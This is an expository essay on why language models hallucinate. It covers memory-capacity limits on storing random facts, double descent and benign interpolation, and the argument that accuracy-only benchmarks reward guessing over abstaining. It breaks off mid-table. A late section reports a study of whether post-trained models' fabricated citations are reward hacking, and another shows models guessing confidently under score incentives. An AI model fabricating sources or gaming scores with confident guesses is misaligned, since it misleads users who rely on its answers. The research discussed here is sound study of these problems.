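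Here h(D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. Storing a fact perfectly takes log₂ K bits. The subtracted terms are the bits a system saves if it is allowed to get a fraction D of its answers wrong. It saves h(D) bits because it needn't keep track of which answers are wrong, and D log₂(K − 1) bits because each wrong answer may be any of the other K − 1.

With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes 3.32 bits per fact. Allowing an error rate of 42% reduces this to 3.32 − 0.98 − 1.33 ≈ 1 bit, so a system with 1 bit per fact gets at least about 42% of the facts it has seen wrong. If it used the same memory to store 30% of the facts perfectly and guessed the rest, it would get 63% wrong. So when memory is scarce and a system has to answer every question, it again does best by storing a little about every fact.

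Seeing more facts does not necessarily make such a system worse overall. Wang and colleagues consider a case with 5,000 questions and 160 bits of memory. The lowest possible error across all questions falls from 89.6% when the system has seen 25 answers to 83.1% when it has seen all 5,000. Meanwhile, the error on facts it has seen rises from zero to 83.1%.

To test this, they taught language models invented names, each paired with a random digit from 0 to 9, and varied the number of names and the LoRA rank. These are the error rates of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on names it had seen in training:

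| Names taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Guessing gives an error of 90%, so at 28,672 names the two smaller adapters had learned almost nothing usable. Three other models, tested only at rank 16, showed the same rise in error. Rewording the questions also raised the error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, taught 2,048 names, got 5.2% of questions wrong when they matched the training sentences and 19.6% wrong when Wang and colleagues paraphrased them.

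The direction of these results fits the theorem, but the adapters probably did not run out of room. The 28,672 digits come to about 95,000 bits, while even the rank-4 adapter has around 3 million trainable weights, by a rough count from the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B. Each name appeared only 20 times in training, in two wordings over ten passes, so part of the error may come from too little training. Wang and colleagues treat rank as a stand-in for memory and do not convert it into bits.

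### One budget for rules and facts

In both of these models the facts are purely random. Xu and colleagues add rules, and use their division of a model's information into rules, atomic facts and excess memorisation to work out what is left for the facts. If the system accepts every atomic fact, and such facts are rare among plausible claims, then

bits for the rules + bits implied by the generalisation gap + (number of atomic facts) × log₂(1/false-positive rate) ≤ memory budget

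The generalisation gap is evidence of excess memorisation, but the amount it guarantees is small. With 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, a gap of 10 percentage points guarantees only about 72 bits of excess memorisation.

Suppose the system with 1,000 bits also learns addition. The addition program takes 344 bits, which leaves 6.56 bits for each of the 100 phone numbers. Even if the system adds perfectly and has no generalisation gap, its false-positive rate at perfect recall is now at least 1 in 94, and about 106,000 false numbers pass as true for each person, up from 9,800. The system has become worse at recognising false phone numbers because it used some of its memory to learn addition.

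Generalisation and factual accuracy also require opposite behaviour from a model. A model has a small generalisation gap if its losses are similar on training examples and new ones. But if facts are random and the training set contains all of them, a model can only tell facts from non-facts by telling training examples from everything else. A model that can't do this is as confident in new false claims as it is in facts, which Xu and colleagues describe as a kind of unwanted generalisation.

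Xu and colleagues trained networks with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on facts about imaginary entities. Some facts were atomic, and others followed from two atomic facts by a rule, as with Alice's grandmother. They set the threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted how many false versions of the atomic facts passed. Smaller networks generally did best when a moderate share of the training facts were rule-based, while the mixture mattered less for larger ones. When they raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and 6,400 but kept the number of training facts the same, networks of a given size generally accepted more falsehoods, and it took a larger network to accept none.

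These counts fit a shared budget, but there may be another explanation. The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring true fact, which can be one the network was supposed to infer. A network that has learned the rules badly may give such a fact a very low score, which lowers the threshold and lets in false atomic claims even if the network's memory for atomic facts is intact.

### Are real facts random?

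All three theorems depend on randomness, but most knowledge has some structure. Wang and colleagues reply that they use random facts as a baseline with every shortcut removed, not as a description of real knowledge. Structure reduces the number of separate facts a system has to store. In their model, if each stored fact answers ten questions, then 5,000 questions need only 500 facts.

In tests where every question had its own random answer, models got 44.7% of 8,192 questions wrong. When the same number of questions depended on only 820 underlying facts, they got 9.1% wrong. But the benefit was smaller than a simple count of facts would suggest. Models got 56.3% wrong on 28,672 questions that depended on 2,868 facts, compared with only 8.3% on 2,048 independent facts, so they evidently also had trouble working out answers from the facts.

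Structure in the facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a phone number's area code follows from the address, the theorems still apply to the remaining digits. Guo and Li give legal cases and bibliographic entries as real examples of facts that look random and that models often get wrong. The theorems explain little about why a model miscounts the letters in a word or gets a sum wrong.

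### Billions of weights

A language model with billions of weights seems to have room for a great many random facts, such as phone numbers. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) argues that errors about facts in the training data can in principle be corrected, because a system only has to fit a finite number of past cases. Errors about cases outside the training data are unavoidable in his view, because no system can have seen everything. Guo and Li's theorem is compatible with this, because enough memory removes the errors it describes. It is still an open question how much of a large model's memory goes to random facts.

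Guo and Li reply that structure displaces random facts, because grammar and common patterns come up in almost every sentence, so learning them reduces the loss far more than learning one person's birthday. Each extra bit stored per person also removes fewer errors than the one before. In the phone book, going from 10 bits to 11 removes about 4,900 false numbers per person, the next bit removes about 2,400, and the one after that about 1,200. Training that minimises average loss therefore puts little pressure on a model to store the last few bits.

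They support this with an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 invented biographies. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in the training text, and a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Both models wrote fluent but false biographies instead of leaving gaps. But four appearances may be too few to learn from, whatever the size of the network, so the larger model's errors don't necessarily mean that it had run out of capacity.

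Guo and Li's adapters stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable weight, about a tenth of what their small networks stored. This shows that the number of weights can greatly overstate the memory budget for a family of facts. It does not show how large that budget is in a commercial language model, and the theorem predicts serious trouble only if the budget is small.

### Stricter thresholds

If a system is optimal under log-loss, raising the score it requires to accept a claim cannot remove the accepted falsehoods without also removing the facts, because they all have the same score.

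Trained networks are not exactly optimal, and a developer might also choose a different goal in training. Xu and colleagues prove a limit that applies whatever the goal. With R bits per fact and a recall of α, and with facts again rare among plausible claims,

false-positive rate ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

For the phone book with 10 bits per number, this gives:

| Recall | Lowest false-positive rate | False numbers accepted per person |
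|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | about 9,800 |
| 90% | about 1 in 3,200 | about 3,100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 4.2 million | about 2 |

Giving up half of the true numbers would eliminate nearly all the false ones, a much better trade-off than the phrase "hallucination is optimal" suggests. But this works only if the facts are stored with that level of recall as the target. A system trained for perfect recall and given a higher threshold afterwards may fall far short of the bottom row. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to put more weight on rejecting false claims during training. How much a model should abstain then depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention, which is also the issue in the argument about scoring.

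A second model that checks the first one's answers is subject to the same limit, because the two form a single system that accepts or rejects claims. Bowen Xu adds that the checker also has to generalise to cases it has never seen, so it will make mistakes too. A checker improves the trade-off only if it uses information that the first model lacks, for example by looking up a phone number in a phone book.

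## The case that large networks do not overfit

A network with too little memory accepts false phone numbers. Engineers got good results from networks with far more weights than training examples, although under classical learning theory a network with plenty of memory risks the opposite problem, storing its training examples one by one and then failing on new cases. A simple experiment showed how poorly the theory explained these results.

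### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They then replaced every label with a class picked at random, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. For the results below, they turned off regularisers, which are measures against overfitting such as weight decay.

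| Network | Weights | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy | True labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

All three networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training images when the labels were true. The Inception network therefore had a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although its size was the same. The number of weights doesn't explain the differences between networks either. The plain network has only slightly more weights than Inception but made over three times as many errors on new photographs.

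Fitting the random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples, where d is the number of values that describe each example. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

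Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test accuracy for the whole set of functions that a network can represent, and the bound must hold for any labels. Since random labels produced a gap of 90 points, any such bound for these networks must be at least 90 points, even on real photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that considering only the functions that training can reach doesn't solve this problem, because training also reached functions that fit random labels.

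The random-label experiment doesn't contradict the Occam bound, because the bound depends on the length of each rule's own description. Recording 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them almost always needs a description at least that long. With 50,000 examples, the bound gives no guarantee for descriptions longer than about 144,000 bits, which is correct for a network that has learned nothing useful. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against judging a network by its number of weights, but not against minimum description length.

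### Double descent

Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve that falls as a model gains parameters and can represent more of the pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the curve to larger models than textbooks cover.

In the main experiment, a model learned to read handwritten digits from 10,000 training images. It computed N fixed random features of each image and took a weighted sum of them, and training set only the weights. As N grew, test error first fell and then rose in a U shape. At N = 10,000, where the model could just fit every training image, it did no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell again and ended up below the lowest point of the U. This shape is called double descent, and the point where a model can just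 fit its training data is the interpolation threshold. For a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, the threshold was at about 40,000 weights, or one for each combination of training image and class.

A model with one training example shows why the peak occurs there. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, but the example is mislabelled as 1. If the model has one feature, whose value on that example happens to be 0.1, it can fit the example only with a weight of 10. On a new input where the feature's value is 1, it then predicts 10. If the model instead has 100 features, with values of around 1 or −1 at random, weights of about 0.01 each are enough to fit the example. On a new input their contributions mostly cancel, so the prediction is typically off by about 0.1. Both models fit the wrong answer exactly, but the one with more parameters makes a much smaller error on new inputs.

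With 10,000 features and 10,000 examples, only one set of weights fits, and some combination of the features is almost certain to be very weak in the training images, so the weights on that combination have to be very large. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). When they fitted a curve to ten points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced a scaled version of this norm from about 695 to 159 and made the curve smoother.

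The same thing happens with polynomials. Lavie and colleagues fit noisy measurements with polynomials that have more terms than data points. Their procedure fits as much of the data as it can with the low-degree terms and uses the high-degree ones for the rest. With fewer terms than points, they had to choose the number of terms carefully, but with far more terms than points, almost any number worked.

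The threshold depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. A model with 10,000 features is well past the threshold with 2,000 examples, but with 10,000 examples it is right at the threshold, where test error peaks. More data can therefore make a model worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this in the simplest case.

### Training for longer

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent in modern networks and also within a single training run. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes such a set-up, with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data and 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. In a similar experiment with 20% wrong labels, reported in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), error fell, rose and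 fell again during training in networks above a certain width. Narrower networks had no second fall within 4,000 passes.

Nakkiran and colleagues think that model size and training time have the same effect, because both increase the amount of data that a training procedure can fit. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) disputes this for training time. It attributes double descent during training to several overlapping U-shaped curves, and shows that this pattern can also occur in models with too few parameters to fit their training data exactly. If that's right, only double descent by model size is evidence about the effects of size.

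The double descent peak is larger when more labels are wrong, and *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that some networks have no peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't show up in studies of how language models improve with size. This is unsurprising, given that the 8-billion-parameter model from the first section had nearly 1,900 training tokens per weight and so was nowhere near fitting them all exactly. Similarly, Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need a billion weights to reach the threshold on ImageNet, and thought the classical curve a better guide for smaller networks. Double descent undermines the general claim that more parameters mean more overfitting, but the best evidence that language models don't overfit is still that they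 see most of their training text about once.

Researchers often call a perfect fit that does little harm "benign overfitting". Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because overfitting means a fit that worsens performance. Lavie and colleagues also distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting. Tempered overfitting means that fitting the noise clearly hurts but the model remains roughly right. When overfitting is catastrophic, the model is wrong almost everywhere, as at the peak of double descent. Benign interpolation can still involve a wide generalisation gap. If 15% of labels are wrong at random in both the training data and new data, even the best possible network that fits its training labels perfectly has a gap of at least 15 percentage points.

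### Why training finds simple functions

A large network can represent a vast number of functions that fit its training data, and most of them are useless on new cases. The usual explanation for why large networks can still generalise is a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to find one of the simpler functions that fit.

For linear models, standard training provably ends at the solution with the smallest norm if the weights start at zero. Each update adds multiples of the training examples to the weights, so the weights never gain a component that has no effect on the training predictions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the same ingredients explain benign interpolation in general: a flexible set of functions, a loss that penalises a poor fit, and a bias towards simple solutions. He notes that double descent was observed decades ago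 and also occurs in linear models, so it needs no explanation peculiar to deep networks. Past the peak in test error, larger models can be more compressible than smaller ones with a similar training error.

The parameter count may overstate how much a large network has stored. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) instead estimated how many parameters' worth of flexibility a network uses in its predictions. Past the threshold, this estimate kept rising for training images but fell for new ones. The parameter count can also be too low. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α, but unlimited capacity in the classical sense. With a large enough α, the curve can fit arbitrary labels on any number of points, provided one can choose where the points lie.

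Part of the bias toward simple functions may exist before training starts. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Someone who tried random settings until one fitted the data would therefore tend to get one of these simpler functions.

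Size alone does not guarantee a simple result, however, and whether a large network generalises depends a good deal on how engineers train it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of its random starting weights. With a basic training method and small steps, every version got more than 99.5% of the training images right, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the range shrank to 4.3 points. With a well-tuned version of the basic method, which included weight decay, the starting scale made no difference and test accuracy was 94.2%.

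It is also unclear which kind of simplicity matters. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with the smallest-norm solution and got an error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. They concluded that a small norm explains only a small part of generalisation.

### Bounds for language models

If large networks end up with simple functions, one should be able to describe them in relatively few bits and prove that they generalise. PAC-Bayes bounds do this for a spread of possible weights instead of a single rule. Let P be a distribution over weights that someone fixes before seeing the data, and Q the distribution after training. In a common form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

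average test error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Hinton and van Camp used the divergence KL(Q‖P), in bits, to measure the description length of their noisy weights. It replaces the description length L in the Occam bound, and equals L when Q is a single rule to which P assigns probability 2^(−L).

Such a bound is useful only if the network can be heavily compressed. For the small Inception network, trained on 50,000 images, the Occam bound guarantees a generalisation gap under 50 percentage points only if the network's description fits into about 36,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per weight.

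Language models have much more data. At 16 bits per weight, the 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 billion bits. If its 15 trillion training tokens were independent examples, the Occam bound would allow a gap of only about 5 percentage points in how often it predicts the wrong next token, even without compression. But tokens in the same document depend on one another. If each document counts as one example and documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion examples, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the model fits into about 43 billion bits, or 5.4 per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the bound allows a gap of 86 points, which is too large to be useful.

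Lotfi and colleagues published two sets of bounds for language models in 2024. The first were non-vacuous, meaning that they guarantee more than one would know without them, and the second treated individual tokens as the data points. Finzi and colleagues then looked at models trained with around 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the simple Occam bound is the same for models of every size if each weight takes the same number of bits. It is 53 points at 16 bits per weight and 26 at 4 bits. Larger models can therefore have better bounds only if something else improves. Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models' losses vary less and that their weights lose less accuracy when stored at a fixed number of bits.

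Ebtekar and colleagues count the results of Lotfi and colleagues as encouraging, but they also cite negative results and consider it unclear whether such explanations apply to the networks people use. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a compression bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data also happen to be compressible under P. The bound is valid for any P, but it does not explain why real data should lead to short descriptions.

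### Why prefer simple functions at all?

Ebtekar and colleagues take up this question with a small puzzle. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The puzzle is to work out what it returns for 0.

The three observations are consistent with 19¹⁶ functions, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct for the same number of them. Most people would answer 0, which is correct if f(x) = x. Another function, which adds (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to x and takes the remainder after division by 19, fits the observations just as well but returns 9 for 0. This is an instance of the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that no learner does better than chance averaged over all possible functions.

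A limit on memory doesn't guarantee that a learner will generalise. A learner that can choose from only 361 functions is unlikely to overfit much once it has a reasonable number of examples, but a list of 361 could be drawn up to include either f(x) = x or the rival. A learner with the wrong list can't fit the data at all. A learner that can choose any function, but prefers some to others, can always fit the data, but it generalises only if its preference suits the problem. Past experience can't justify the preference without circularity, because learning a preference from earlier problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same theorem applies.

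Their answer builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method from the 1960s that predicts using every possible computer program, with each L-bit program weighted by about 2^(−L). Its total log-loss exceeds that of any L-bit program by at most about L bits. The one-line program for the million sums from 0 + 0 to 999 + 999 takes 376 bits. A Solomonoff predictor using the same language would therefore lose at most about 376 bits on the entire table, which takes 11 million bits as a list.

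A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the rival function could be the simplest one. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let programs use everything the learner can access, including other languages and stored data. A function then counts as simple if its description is short given those resources. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than the learner only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks, for example if someone has written the answers into it.

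No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the evidence that neural networks resemble it is preliminary. Some researchers have trained networks to approximate it on data from random programs. Researchers do not yet know whether the bias of wide networks towards narrow ones extends to short programs in general.

Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing shortly before that paper appeared, criticise the whole family of simplicity explanations. Theorems in classical theory link the simplicity of a set of functions to generalisation. The newer accounts apply the word "simplicity" to a property of a single function, such as a small norm or a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this label makes a substantial assumption about the world look like an application of Occam's razor. They consider several ways to defend the assumption. The world itself may be simple, but they find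 this too sweeping to explain much. People may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or the assumption may hold only in some subjects.

Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem partly resolves this, because it makes the choice of language less arbitrary and requires no assumption about the data. But it guarantees only that no accessible method would have done much better, and they accept that the predictions may still be poor. Why simple functions predict so much of the real world remains unexplained.

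### Capping size or penalising complexity

A hard cap on the number of weights differs from a soft preference for simple solutions, and the difference is important to the case for limits. A hard cap was meant to prevent overfitting by leaving no room for memorisation. In the experiments on double descent, however, a cap near the interpolation threshold gave the worst results, and removing the cap gave better results than the best-chosen cap. A developer may still want a small network because it costs less to run, but preventing overfitting is no longer a good reason to choose one.

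A soft preference, such as minimum description length or Hinton and van Camp's penalty, keeps its rationale, because it never depended on the number of weights. Larger networks may even make it easier to satisfy such a preference, since they offer more solutions to choose from. Explicit penalties are not essential, as Zhang and colleagues showed by turning them off, but regularisers can help a great deal. On ImageNet, the Inception network got 59.8% of new photographs right without any and 77.8% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay together. (Most of that gain came from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and is not a limit on memory.)

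None of this helps with random facts, because no simple function predicts them. Even Solomonoff induction would need about 23 bits for each new phone number, as many as a plain list would.

In the random-label experiment, the labels had no relation to the photographs, so the networks could only memorise them, like numbers in a phone book. If Inception could store 3.5 bits per parameter, as Morris and colleagues measured in their small networks, its weights could hold about 35 times as much information as the labels required. It recalled all 50,000 labels but got nine out of ten new photographs wrong. It had no way to abstain, so it gave every new photograph a label.

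## The case that scoring rewards false answers, whatever the model's size

Unlike those image classifiers, a language model can answer "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces models that guess, and that later training fails to remove the habit because the tests developers use to compare models reward it. Their paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in its final form in *Nature* in April 2026.

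### Writing and judging

The argument begins by showing that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject, of which |V| are valid and |E| are false. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements from real text and the other half are falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test if one counts it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then

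share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof treats the two kinds of test error separately.

- If the model accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the test errors.
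- Suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text, which adds 5 percentage points to its test error. If δ is zero, 10% of its own output also lies below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them, with a probability of at most 1/|E| each. The rest is false.

The earlier model for guessing a stranger's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets the valid half of the test wrong. By the bound, at least 2 × 50% − 1/364 ≈ 99.7% of its answers will be false. The true figure, 364/365, is almost the same.

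A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but if real text gives a date where the model abstains, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The result therefore applies only to models that are roughly calibrated in this sense. Pretraining tends to produce such models, because if δ were not zero, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would reduce the training loss. Later training need not preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

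### Facts that appear once

One can estimate a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that are the only example about their subject. If the singleton rate is 20%, a calibrated pretrained model should give false answers at least about 20% of the time.

The explanation uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random and treat it as new, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday. So about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen. A calibrated model states a date for those people as often as real text does, and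 nearly always gets it wrong.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, not people. If the other 800 statements concern 40 celebrities, 200 of the 240 people are singletons, but the rate is still 20%. Using it assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

The full theorem subtracts some smaller terms. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

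error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, this guarantees an error of 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. With fewer than about 330,000 it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

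The theorem counts errors about facts that never appeared in training, not errors about the singletons themselves. It uses singletons only to estimate how many of those unseen facts there are. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a learner whose error comes very close to the bound. This learner perfectly remembers every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the rest, so more memory would not help it.

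### Models too weak for the pattern

Errors can also occur because no setting of a model's weights represents the pattern well. Let opt be the lowest error rate on the test that any setting could reach. The bound then becomes

error ≥ 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because both end in "out of". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only choices, it will be wrong at least half the time on average. They attribute errors in counting letters to a similar weakness, since models read text as tokens rather than letters.

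Capacity matters here because a network with too little memory for its facts also has no good setting. But the bound can be very weak in that case. The shortlist system for the phone book, which can only answer by picking at random from 9,766 numbers, has an error of about 0.05% on the test, because nearly all random false numbers are off the shortlist. The bound therefore guarantees only that at least 0.1% of its answers are false, when 99.99% are.

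The singleton rate does not easily explain why models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear in the training text several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may be the cause, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Too little memory for references would be one form of poor representation.

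### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This holds for a model of any size that can't answer every question. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

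They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Told to guess? | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

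Without the instruction, o4-mini comes out ahead on accuracy although it makes nearly four times as many errors. The instruction reverses the order.

The figures for GPT-5-mini also suggest that its abstentions partly tracked its limits. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so it had evidently abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Even when it was free to abstain, though, only 43% of the answers it gave were correct.

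### Stating the penalty

The remedy is to penalise errors and to tell the model the penalty. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint has 2 here, a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9.

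Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add an open rubric, which states the scoring in the question itself. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better than a bold one only when the penalty is heavy. If the question states the penalty, the best policy is always to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such rubrics to the main tests, because separate tests for hallucination have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing.

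In an experiment published in *Nature*, they tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. In February 2026 they had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Each cell gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, scoring unstated | Penalty of 1, scoring unstated | No penalty, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
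|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowers every model's score, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. With open rubrics, it raises every score. But the results without a penalty can't be compared directly, because when the rubric told models never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues used a different safeguard that picked the better of the two answers. When errors lose a point, the safeguard helps whether or not the model knows the scoring. Stating the penalty mainly helps models without the safeguard, since they can then abstain more.

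At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Nobody trained a model with open rubrics in this experiment, so it doesn't show how far such training would reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

### Does scoring cause the guessing?

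*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation, arguing that a transformer must always generate a continuation, so incentives affect only its style. This objection is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training has taught models to guess, looking at invented references in answers to 900 questions about law, science and medicine. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.) The study compared pretrained models with later versions of the same models, twelve versions in all. The share of fabrications rose from 4.8% before the later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later versions than in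 the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

The weights were the same with and without the request, so a difference in memory can't explain the request's effect, although a shortage of memory may explain why the models had no real references to give. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the later training would increase fabrication most where fabricating was most tempting, and this did not happen. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to cite something. An experiment that changes the reward during training would be needed to settle the question.

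### Can a small model know its limits?

A small model need not hallucinate more than a large one if it can always abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it may even have an easier task. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence each time. They add that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

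Guo and Li accept that abstention would solve the problem for a model that could reliably tell the facts it knows from the ones it doesn't. But making that distinction also takes memory, according to their membership-testing theorem. They also cite studies in which models that were free to abstain still made confident errors and refused questions they could have answered.

The Māori example works because everything the model lacks belongs to one subject, so a short rule marks the boundary. In the phone book example, a system with 1,000 bits could store 39 scattered numbers, using 93 of them to record whose numbers they were. If it stored the numbers in alphabetical order instead, it would need only about 7 bits to record where it stopped, and would have room for 42 numbers. A system therefore needs fewer bits to record the limits of its knowledge when the missing facts form a block than when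 they are scattered among the known ones. The facts that a language model partly retains are probably scattered too, since retention depends on how often each fact appeared in its training text.

The two accounts start from different assumptions:

| | Scoring account | Memory account |
|---|---|---|
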